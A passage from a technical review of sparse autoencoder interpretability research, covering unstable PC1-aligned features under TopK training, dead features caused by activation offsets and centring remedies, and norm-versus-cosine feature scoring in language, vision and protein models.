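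The solutions behave very differently when a researcher removes a feature. Removing $d_+$ from the 60-degree pair leaves $100\,d_-$, which is 50 along PC1 and −86.6 along $u$. The target was 100 along PC1 and 0 along $u$, so the error is 50 along PC1 and 86.6 along $u$. Its length is 100, and three quarters of the squared error lies along $u$. Removing both features also gives an error of length 100, but all of it lies along PC1.

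| Angle from PC1 | Each coefficient | Sum | Error after removing one feature | Part of it outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 57.7 | 115.5 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| 60° | 100 | 200 | 100 | 86.6 |
| 80° | 287.9 | 575.9 | 287.9 | 283.6 |

The error grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. Zero ablation therefore gives such a feature a high importance score, because removing it breaks a cancellation. The score is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

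### Tiles and canonical features

Trained dictionaries spread PC1 over far more than two features. Delisle and Tan measure each feature's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine of the angle between them, so a feature at 60 degrees to PC1 has an alignment of 0.25. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recur at about the normal rate for the dictionary. Only 0% to 2.6% of features recur in the band that starts at 0.01, or at 0.03 in some models. The features in this band are the tiles, which together reconstruct PC1. Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles. They make up about 1% of its live features, but their share of total ablation importance is 2 to 66 times their share of live features. The Gemma models have the two lowest multiples.

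Five of the ten dictionaries also contain canonical features, which have an alignment of at least 0.6 with PC1. Gemma-2-2B has two and the other four have one each. These features recur in every run, partly because two directions close to PC1 must also be fairly close to each other.

Llama-3.1-8B has tiles too, 62 of them, with a sharing rate of 3%. They are active almost only on the start token and account for less of the total importance, so they make up less of the top 50.

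On outlier tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features have an alignment of at least 0.01 with PC1, so the SAE uses nearly all its active features for these tokens to represent one direction. Suppose 63 equal features with an alignment of 0.04 reconstruct a GPT-2 outlier 3,000 units from the mean. Each needs a coefficient of about 240, and removing one leaves an error of about 230 outside PC1, more than three times an ordinary token's typical distance from the mean in those directions.

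The random initialization may explain why training ends up with so many tiles. Each encoder row begins as a copy of its decoder direction, so on an outlier token TopK selects the 64 features closest to PC1. With 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, those 64 already reconstruct about half of the outlier's PC1 value, by a rough calculation. Training then only has to adjust them until their sum fits, after which little error remains along PC1 to push them towards a common direction. Which features start in this role depends on the seed.

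The number of tiles in GPT-2 partly supports this account. Across ten seeds, the median was 35 with $k=32$ and 65 with $k=64$, and doubling the dictionary size barely changed it (64). But $k=128$ produced only about 70 tiles, so the number doesn't grow in proportion to $k$.

Delisle and Tan also changed the initialization, placing one feature on PC1 and then letting training move it freely. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. Evidently, TopK training keeps an aligned solution if it starts with one but doesn't reach it from random directions. However, content FVU worsened from 14.9% to 16.5%, and the number of live features dropped from 2,864 to 2,106.

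### Removing the two parts separately

If tiles cause damage by breaking a cancellation, most of the damage should come from the part of each feature that lies outside PC1. Delisle and Tan removed GPT-2's top 50 features one at a time, and the increases in prediction loss added up to 4.83. Removing only the parts outside PC1 gave a total of 4.71, and removing only the parts along PC1 gave 0.06. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the three totals were 5.50, 5.07 and 0.28.

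This test is weaker than it looks because any feature nearly perpendicular to PC1 has most of its effect outside PC1, whether or not it takes part in a cancellation. The same pattern also appears in Gemma-2-9B, where most of the top features do recur.

Removing the features together separates the two cases better. In the two-feature example, removing both leaves an error only along PC1. When Delisle and Tan removed Qwen's top 50 features all at once, the parts along PC1 raised the loss by 4.43 and the parts outside it by 1.98. Removing them one at a time had given the opposite order. Losses don't add up exactly, but a change this large is consistent with features that cancel one another outside PC1.

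They also measured how much the features' contributions cancel in the activations. For a group of features, they summed the squared lengths of the contributions outside PC1 and divided by the squared length of the combined contribution. Unrelated features should give a ratio near 1, and random groups gave 0.89 to 0.99. Groups of PC1-aligned features gave 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

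### Charging for large coefficients

The proof implies that a small penalty on coefficient size should make the important features reproducible. To test this, Delisle and Tan added $\beta\lVert z\rVert_1$ to the TopK loss and trained five GPT-2 SAEs at each of four penalty strengths. The last two columns cover features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3.

| $\beta$ | Top-50 sharing | Active features per token | Content FVU | Partly aligned features | Their sharing rate |
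|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 13.9% | 65 | 3% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 13.9% | 97 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 13.9% | 461 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 13.9% | 1,307 | 72% |

Top-50 sharing rises from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. It also rises in Pythia-1.4B, from 10% without a penalty to 94% at $\beta=0.1$. The penalised runs used the same data as the unpenalised ones, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason for the inversion.

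The details only partly fit the two-feature example, in which one aligned feature should replace the tiles. The number of partly aligned features grew twentyfold, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but the same ones now appeared in different runs. The larger share of PC1 in these features does not fully explain this agreement. After Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from matched pairs of top-50 features, the average cosine between the remainders still rose from 0.17 to 0.83.

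Centring may be part of the reason, because it shifts ordinary tokens along PC1 to the side opposite the outliers. If a feature includes some of this shift, the dictionary can represent an ordinary token using coefficients that add up to a smaller total.

The penalty is also fragile. In the separate ten-seed experiment on GPT-2, the same $\beta=0.3$ made the SAE collapse. A median of 53 features stayed alive, the average token had 0.05 active features, and content FVU was 100%. Total FVU, the usual score, was still only 4.6%, meaning that the nearly empty dictionary explained about 95% of the total variance. That experiment also limited the size of each gradient step, which may have caused the collapse.

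### The choice of sparsity rule

Existing sparsity rules differ in whether they charge for large coefficients, so they provide another test. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with five rules on eight models. They ranked only the 1,500 features with the strongest activations, which is why some TopK values differ from those given earlier. The table shows top-50 sharing in six of the models:

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with $\ell_1$ |
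|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10% | 18% | 26% | 15% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

With ReLU and an $\ell_1$ penalty, which penalizes the size of every coefficient, feature recurrence stays between 95% and 100% in all eight models. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't penalize coefficient size, and their top 50 features recur less often than the rest of the dictionary wherever PC1 accounts for at least 93% of the variance. The JumpReLU version used here set its thresholds on a schedule instead of learning them.

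Gated SAEs give erratic results. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty's weight from 7 to 8 lifted top-50 sharing from 15% to 77%. Gated SAEs have two paths, and the one that sets the coefficients' size carries no penalty. To isolate the cause, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the coefficients themselves in GPT-2. At $\beta=0.1$, sharing rose from 11% to 89% when this new penalty updated only the parameters that set the coefficients' size, but was only 10% when it updated only the encoder weights that both paths use.

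ReLU with $\ell_1$ also makes the rest of the dictionary more stable, so PC1 alone doesn't explain its high top-50 figures. About 70% to 85% of all its features recur, compared with 46% to 66% for TopK. This greater stability comes with worse reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, an $\ell_1$ SAE with 62 active features per token had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with 64 had 10% unstable features and explained 89%.

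### Dense features in opposite pairs

Dictionaries behave differently when a direction matters on many tokens instead of a few. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Many of these features come in antipodal pairs, with nearly opposite directions. SAE coefficients can't be negative, so a pair lets the dictionary represent both ends of one line. In most layers, one such pair reconstructs most of the first principal component (PC1), with a cosine above 0.75. Changing the sparsity or the size of the dictionary neither removed the PC1 features nor added many more.

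To test whether SAE training creates the dense features, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the subspace they span from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense features. Removing an equally large set of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense directions come from the model's activations. The individual features may still be arbitrary, because an SAE can learn axes that span a dense subspace without matching the directions the model uses.

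Dorrell derives the antipodal pairs from the $\ell_1$ objective. For data that vary along a single line, the best dictionary never needs more than two features, even if some of the data form a distant cluster. With a very small penalty, the best centre is the median, since it minimises the total distance to the data. If more than half of the tokens are at one end of the line, the median is also there, and one feature is enough to represent the rest. Otherwise the data extend in both directions from the median, and the dictionary needs two features pointing in opposite directions.

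Massive activations are rare, so this theory predicts a single aligned feature for them. The prediction assumes an $\ell_1$ penalty and data with no other structure. TopK removes the penalty, so it also removes the reason to prefer one feature over 60. Real activations also have more structure than a single line, and even with the penalty, the GPT-2 SAEs at $\beta=0.3$ had about ten features with an alignment above 0.3.

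### Limits of the explanation

The inversion depends partly on how researchers measure importance. Setting a tile to zero is an extreme change, because the tile normally has a large and nearly constant value on an outlier token. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each nonzero coefficient with another nonzero value of the same feature, which leaves much of the cancellation in place. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Top-50 sharing was 96.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 83% in GPT-2, but only 52% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

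Other common measures can be worse than zero ablation. Multiplying each coefficient by its gradient gave 12.5% in GPT-2 and 0% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also lowered the figure for Gemma-2-9B from 92% to 16%, although zero ablation had shown no inversion in that model.

In GPT-2, removing a tile mainly harms one prediction per text, the one the model makes from the first token. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position from the loss used for ranking, top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. A researcher who ignores that position would see much less of the inversion in this model.

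The proof covers only activations that lie entirely along PC1, whereas real outliers have other content that must share the same 64 coefficients. Delisle and Tan retrained only the PC1-aligned features from 40 random starts across eight models, keeping the rest of each dictionary fixed. None of the new sets came within 1% of the original reconstruction error. One set of PC1-aligned features therefore can't simply replace another in a trained dictionary, because the other features have adapted to the original set.

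There are also too few tiles to explain seed dependence in general. Removing PC1 before training, or excluding PC1-aligned features from the ranking, makes the top 50 features far more reproducible. But with PC1 removed, only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary recurs across seeds, about the same as before. Most unstable features need another explanation, such as the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues describe.

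Tiles match that explanation only partly, because the proof constrains only one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the subspaces spanned by PC1-aligned features in different runs had an average squared cosine of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces of the same size and 1 for identical subspaces.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, propose a more general cause of instability. They argue that the features are undetermined, whatever the data, because the SAE objective covers only one layer's activations and doesn't account for how the next layer transforms them. If they are right, removing outliers can make an importance ranking reproducible, but not the whole dictionary.

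## Constant offsets and features that never activate

A constant offset can stop most of a dictionary's features from activating. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same architecture, dictionary size and sparsity on models of text, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no features were dead (never activated) on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In a dictionary of 8,192 features, that leaves about 2,300 to describe the activations. Within the protein language model ESM3, more than 80% of features were dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones.

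Simon and colleagues found that most of the features were already dead before the first training step, although they had first suspected that outliers distort the gradients and gradually break the encoder.

### A shift that no input can change

For each feature, the encoder computes a pre-activation, the number that the nonlinearity then keeps or sets to zero. When training starts, the biases are zero, so the pre-activation is the dot product of the feature's encoder weights $w_i$ with the activation. Splitting the activation into its mean $\mu$ and the remainder gives

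$$z_i=w_i^\top\mu+w_i^\top(x-\mu).$$

The term $w_i^\top\mu$, the shift, depends on how well the feature's weights align with the mean and is the same for every token. The other term, the signal, varies with the input.

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, one of which is always 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The entries of a random weight vector of length 1 have a typical size of 1/64. The constant dimension therefore shifts the pre-activation up or down by about 16, while the other dimensions together move it by about 1. A feature with a shift of −16 never activates, and one with a shift of +16 has a positive pre-activation on every token. Only the few features with almost no weight on the constant dimension activate on some tokens and not others.

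The outlier severity $\gamma$ measures how far shifts outweigh signals:

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. In the example, $\gamma=1{,}000/64\approx16$, close to the value of about 15 for AlphaFold3. It makes no difference how many dimensions share the offset. Ten dimensions with a mean of 316 give the same $\gamma$ as one with a mean of 1,000.

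### Deriving the two death rates

The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector of length $L$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $L/\sqrt{d}$. Across features, the shifts therefore have standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and the signals on a typical token have standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Their ratio is $\gamma$ for any dimension $d$.

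A feature with a negative shift survives ReLU if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one token. Among $N$ independent tokens, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the 100,000 tokens that Simon and colleagues use to decide whether a feature is dead, $C=4.26$. The feature is therefore dead if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

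$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In a TopK SAE, a positive pre-activation isn't enough, because the feature must also rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ on some token. When $\gamma$ is large, signals hardly change the order of the features, so nearly the same $k$ features win every time, the ones with the largest shifts. The bar is then the shift that only a fraction $k/n$ of features exceed, which lies $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. Replacing zero with this bar in the previous argument gives

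$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This rate includes the features that never pass ReLU, since they can't win the competition either. With $k=64$ and 8,192 features, $t_k=2.42$, and the formulas give these rates:

| $\gamma$ | Never pass ReLU | Never win the TopK competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

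At $\gamma=10$, only about 190 of the 8,192 features ever activate. By symmetry, another 33% of features have positive pre-activations on every token, so even without the competition between features, only a third would switch on or off depending on the input.

The 3% estimate at $\gamma=1$ is too low because shifts and signals are equally large there, so both help set the threshold. A rough correction for this raises the estimate to about 20%. In Simon and colleagues' synthetic tests, the TopK formula became accurate above $\gamma=3$.

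### How well outlier severity predicts death

The synthetic data consisted of sparse sums of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, plus a constant in one dimension. Raising the constant always raised the death rate. To check that the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation matters, rather than the mean alone, Simon and colleagues also varied the standard deviation with the mean fixed. The death rates followed the same curves.

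Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of features dead at initialization was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, with no fitted parameters. These combinations come from only 19 models, and neighbouring layers of a model tend to be similar, so they amount to fewer than 454 independent tests. The formula also gets some absolute rates right. It predicts that 98% of features are dead when $\gamma$ is about 15, as it is in AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, and about 98% were dead in both.

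These correlations depend on normalizing each token before computing $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B is −0.61, because the layers with the worst offsets also have the most variable token norms, which inflate $\sigma$.

The ReLU formula predicts too many dead features when signals have heavy tails. It assumes that the largest of 100,000 signals is about 4.26 standard deviations, but at layer 29 of ESM3 the median maximum over 5,000 random features was 8.0. A feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead according to the formula but activates on a few extreme tokens. Using 8 instead of 4.26 lowers the predicted share of dead ReLU features at $\gamma=10$ from 33% to 21%. In two protein models, Simon and colleagues found 5% to 15% fewer dead features than predicted at layers where $\gamma$ was between about 5 and 15. They recommend treating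 the formula as an upper bound, and it is close when the tails are nearly normal. A feature that activates once in 100,000 tokens counts as alive, but it gets very little gradient.

### Why training revives some features and not others

Since dead features get no gradient, they can only revive if other parameters change. Simon and colleagues tracked this in synthetic data with $\gamma=20$.

Some features were dead because their pre-activations were never among the k largest, which are the only ones TopK keeps. Most of these features revived within about 200,000 steps. The features that TopK keeps first grow until they reconstruct the mean, then shrink, which lowers the pre-activation that other features need to enter the top k. Revival took about as long when the researchers froze the SAE's bias $b$, the vector that it subtracts from every input.

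Features with permanently negative pre-activations can revive only as that bias learns the mean. None revived when the bias was frozen. Training the bias revived them slowly, but some were still dead after 2 million steps (about 8 billion training examples), when the bias had learned about 90% of the mean. At $\gamma=5$ or less, the bias learned 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At 30 or more, it had learned only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of features stayed dead.

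The bias learns slowly because the features learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. The features learn the mean faster because their weights multiply the input, so their gradients grow with the mean, while the bias's gradient does not. When Simon and colleagues froze the features, the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

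Recovery time therefore depends on the size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 start with the same death rate, but the mean has a norm of about 80,000 for AlphaFold3 and about 500 for ESM3. After equal training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. Dividing all activations by one large number should speed up recovery because the bias has less far to move. It does not prevent any of the initial deaths, because $\gamma$ stays the same.

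AuxK, which trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error, does not solve this problem. It applies ReLU to the dead features first, so those with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. It also doesn't make the bias learn faster. It helps by preventing new deaths, which occur when the winning features shrink and the pre-activations of some active features fall below zero. At $\gamma=20$, new deaths cancel about half of the TopK revivals without AuxK, and AuxK prevents nearly all of these deaths. At $\gamma=30$, new deaths cancel almost all the revivals with or without AuxK.

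On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to 25%. AuxK may be less limited at high $\gamma$ than the mechanism suggests, since in one synthetic run at $\gamma=40$ it brought the number of dead features close to zero after about 800,000 steps.

### Starting the bias at the centre

The bias eventually has to learn the mean, so the obvious remedy is to initialize it to the mean. This is equivalent to centring the activations by subtracting their mean before training, and it removes the shift from every pre-activation. On AlphaFold3, centring cut the share of features dead at initialization from 98% to under 5%. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low.

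Centring also improves the features that the SAE learns. In synthetic data with $\gamma=40$, Simon and colleagues measured each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned feature. The average was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. With their default dictionary of 100 features, random directions would score about 0.35, so the uncentred SAE recovered almost nothing.

For ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a feature that detected them well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7:

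| Dictionary size | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary of 2,048 features found more concepts than an uncentred one of 8,192, probably largely because it had more live features. In a related run with more active features per token, only about 1,400 of the 8,192 uncentred features were live.

Having few dead features does not guarantee a good dictionary. When Simon and colleagues gave every ESM3 token the same norm, only about 20% of features died, but the dictionary found fewer concepts than the uncentred baseline.

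Centring also helps with other sparsity rules. In JumpReLU SAEs for DINOv2-L, it lowered the share of dead features from 63% to zero. On AlphaFold3 it also removed all dead features, but more than 640 features were then active on each token, ten times the target. Features can still die later in training if the learning rate or sparsity penalty is too high. A centred ReLU SAE for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 lost about 80% of its features under a strong $\ell_1$ penalty.

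### When the mean is the wrong centre

In 15 of the 19 models, it hardly matters how one defines the centre. In the other four, a few outlier tokens shift the mean so far that subtracting it gives the ordinary tokens a new offset. Simon and colleagues therefore start the bias at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, which a few extreme tokens can barely move. They estimate it from 500 tokens. The table shows the share of features dead at initialization, at the layer of each model where the choice matters most:

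| Model | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four, subtracting the mean was worse than doing nothing.

Something similar may happen in Qwen-2.5-7B, which Simon and colleagues did not test. By a rough estimate, its outliers pull the mean about four times the ordinary distance away from the other tokens. For an SAE centred on the mean, ordinary tokens therefore have a $\gamma$ of about 4, enough to keep most features from activating on them at the start of training. Delisle and Tan centred their SAEs this way, and in Qwen, 5,098 of 14,336 features were active on more than about one token in 1,000. When they removed PC1 before training, which also removes this offset, the number rose to 7,638. In GPT-2,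 where the offset is less than one ordinary distance by the same estimate, nearly all features were active either way. The comparison isn't a clean test, because removing PC1 also frees the features that would otherwise have to reconstruct it.

### Why centring does not cure the effects of outlier tokens

A better centre would prevent this offset, but massive activations would still dominate the variance. Subtracting a fixed vector shifts every token equally, so the covariance does not change, and PC1 keeps its direction and share of the variance. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean of five million activations before training, and their SAEs still had hidden content errors and important features that did not recur.

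### When a few directions hold the variance

The genome model Evo1 was the only model in which centring did not solve the problem at the middle layer. Centring lowered the share of features dead at initialization there from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. TopK caused all of the remaining deaths.

This happens because 4 of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. To see why this stops features from activating, suppose all centred activations lie on one line, so each is $a v$ for a fixed direction $v$ and a number $a$ that varies between tokens. Every pre-activation is then $a\,(w_i^\top v)$. The 64 features with the most positive $w_i^\top v$ activate whenever $a$ is positive, and the 64 with the most negative activate whenever $a$ is negative. The other 8,064 never activate. Evo1's activations vary mainly along a few directions rather than one,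 so more of its features activate.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the components' shares of the variance, after normalizing each token. It is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. They report that centring leaves substantial death when the effective rank is below about 2% of the activation's dimension. These are the eight models with a layer below that line, each at the layer where centring leaves the most features dead at initialization:

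| Model and layer | Effective rank / dimension | Dead without centring | Dead with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B, 1 | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base, 1 | 1.44% | 59.5% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-large, 1 | 1.85% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

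The 2% cut-off is more useful as a warning than as a prediction, because centring alone worked well in three of the eight cases. No other cut-off on effective rank separates the cases cleanly either, since DINOv2-L has a lower effective rank than ESM3 but far fewer dead features.

Whitening, which gives every component the same variance, eliminated initial feature death in each of these layers. Rescaling each dimension separately lowered Evo1's initial death rate only from 73% to 49%, because it does not remove the correlations between dimensions. Active Subspace Initialization leaves the data unchanged and initializes the features within the leading components. On Evo1, it lowered the death rate only when it used one or two components, which confines the whole dictionary to a line or a plane at the start of training.

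### Centring in published recipes

Some published recipes use centring and others do not, mostly without explanation. Simon and colleagues report that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) started the bias at the centre of the activations, but that the recipe in the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* left this step out. Gao and colleagues wrote only that centring helps training and did not test its effect separately.

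"Centring" can also leave an offset in a single dimension almost unchanged. According to Delisle and Tan, the preprocessing for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs subtracts each token's own average across its dimensions. In the example with one dimension at 1,000 and 4,095 others near zero, this lowers the 1,000 by only about 0.24, and the SAE's bias still has to remove the rest.

A January 2025 recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread starts the decoder bias at zero but deals with dead features in two other ways. It sets the encoder biases so that every feature starts at a target activation rate, which Simon and colleagues point out indirectly accounts for the mean. It also adds a small penalty on features that do not activate, which its developers found extremely helpful against dead features. Unlike AuxK, this penalty gives a feature a gradient whenever it is inactive, so it could in principle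 revive features with permanently negative pre-activations, although Simon and colleagues did not test it.

Researchers sometimes avoid the offset by recording activations at a different point in the network. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a TopK SAE for a birdsong model in which about 80% of features were dead from the start. A histogram showed that one of the 1,024 dimensions ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625 across all tokens, while most others stayed within 10 of zero. The first feed-forward block had produced the large value, and no later block removed it.

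The group fixed this by recording activations after the LayerNorm that precedes each feed-forward block, and training then worked normally. The model's LayerNorm normalizes each token and also multiplies each dimension by a learned factor, which was close to zero for the dimension causing the problem. Simon and colleagues found that LayerNorm does not solve the problem, but they only normalized each token, which leaves a constant dimension large relative to the others. Centring alone might not have been enough, because the dimension varied over a range of about 2,000 and could still have held most of the variance. With the group's fix, however, the SAE decomposes the feed-forward block's input rather than the residual stream itself.

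## Token norm and the competition between features

Centring removes what all tokens share, but tokens still differ in norm, and an SAE's encoder responds to these differences. Leaving the biases aside, a feature's pre-activation, or score, is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$w_i^\top x=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,\cos(w_i,x).$$

Doubling a token's norm therefore doubles all its scores, even though its direction stays the same.

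### A batch of two tokens

BatchTopK ranks scores from different tokens together. Suppose a batch has two tokens, the dictionary has two features, and $k=1$, so BatchTopK keeps two of the four scores. Token A has norm 10, token B has norm 100, and both features have encoder weights of length 1.

| Token and feature | Cosine | Inner product | Cosine × norm$^{0.26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, feature 1 | 0.80 | 8 | 1.46 |
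| A, feature 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| B, feature 1 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.50 |
| B, feature 2 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.99 |

Inner-product scoring gives token B both places, although token A's alignment with feature 1 is by far the best in the batch. Cosine scoring gives each token one place. The score in the last column is a compromise that leads to the same choice as the cosine.

The inner product is still the right score for the squared-error objective. If the two features are orthogonal, keeping a coefficient of size $c$ lowers the squared error by $c^2$. Giving both places to token B removes 900 + 225 = 1,125 units of error, while giving one to each token removes 964. The choice is bad only if the extra error removed from token B doesn't matter to the model.

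Tokens with large norms don't always activate many features. A trained encoder can give most features a negative overlap with the outlier direction, and in Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs, beginning-of-sequence tokens had the fewest active features.

Ordinary TopK keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features separately for each token. A token's norm multiplies all its scores equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. The length of a feature's encoder weights does affect the ranking. If feature 2's weights were ten times as long, its score on token A would be 10, and it would displace feature 1. Features that point along high-variance directions also have an advantage. In Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that after centring, the median variance of the scores was 2.9 times as high for live features as for dead ones. There was no sharp cut-off, because some low-variance features stayed live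 by reaching their peak scores on inputs where the dominant features had middling scores.

### The argument for scoring by direction

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue that encoders should score features mainly by direction. Each layer of a modern transformer normalises an activation before reading it. From this they infer that the norm carries little information the model uses, and conclude that a score proportional to the norm measures the wrong thing.

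The starting point is correct for a single layer, since RMSNorm gives $x$ and $2x$ the same output. But cosine scoring doesn't match RMSNorm exactly. It leaves out RMSNorm's learned factors, as Naihin and Stambler acknowledge, and the SAE subtracts its bias before computing the cosine, which changes the activations' directions. With a bias of $(1,0)$, the activations $(2,1)$ and $(4,2)$ become $(1,1)$ and $(3,2)$, which are about 11 degrees apart, even though RMSNorm gives the same output for both original activations.

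To test whether Qwen3-8B uses the norm, Naihin and Stambler took 500 random pairs of tokens from different texts and swapped either their directions or their norms. They measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions, using KL divergence. At layer 18, swapping directions had 219 times as much effect as swapping norms. The ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 across three layers and grew with depth.

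These ratios exaggerate the difference because swapping directions moves an activation farther than swapping norms. If two activations differ by 20% in norm and have a cosine of 0.3, swapping directions moves an activation by about 1.18 times its norm, and swapping norms moves it by 0.2 times. If the effect grows with the square of the distance, the direction swap would have about 35 times the effect even in a model equally sensitive to both. In a second test, Naihin and Stambler compared replacing the direction with a random one to multiplying the norm by 0.5 to 5. Changing the direction had only 2.2 times the effect of changing the norm at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27.

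The norm can affect predictions even though every layer normalises its input, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream. An addition of length 50 at right angles to an activation turns it by 27 degrees if the activation has norm 100, but by only 7 degrees if it has norm 400. A larger norm therefore makes it harder for later layers to change a token's direction. The norm matters less near the end of the network because fewer additions remain.

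Attention sinks are an extreme case, because their huge norms keep their directions almost fixed through dozens of layers. Random swaps hardly test this, since only about eight of the 500 pairs would include an outlier at the rate Delisle and Tan found at this layer.

An SAE could still select features by direction and preserve the norm in some other way. Naihin and Stambler also ran a more direct test of whether the cosine is the better guide to what a feature does. They deleted single feature directions from activations and checked which score better predicted the change in the model's output. The cosine did better for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. When they compared only tokens from the same quarter of the norm distribution, the figure was between 40% and 70%, so much of the cosine's advantage comes from comparisons between tokens of very different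 norms.

### An encoder with a learned exponent

Cosine scores alone don't work, because the decoder must still reconstruct each activation at full size. In an early run at layer 27, where activations have a norm of about 400, an SAE with these scores explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its features were dead. Its coefficients were too small to add up to the activation.

Naihin and Stambler therefore let training decide how much of the norm to keep. With $x_c$ for the activation after subtracting the SAE's bias, the score is

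$$s_i(x)=e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_{\text{enc},i}.$$

The score is a cosine times a constant when $a=0$ and an inner product times a constant when $a=1$. In one version, all features share the exponent $a$. In the other, each feature has its own $b$ and adds its own offset to a shared exponent. Giving every feature a fully independent exponent left 83% of features dead at layer 27. A few features developed higher exponents and captured the large-norm tokens, which raised the BatchTopK threshold above the other features' scores.

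The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million training tokens, 65,536 features and BatchTopK with $k=80$. The accuracy rows below give the average accuracy over eight data sets of sparse probes that use one or five features. The first two rows are averages over three training seeds.

| | Standard | Shared exponent | Exponent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
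| Accuracy from one feature | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Accuracy from five features | 0.789 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Features a language model could describe | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Learned exponent | – | 0.258 | 0.076 (mean) |

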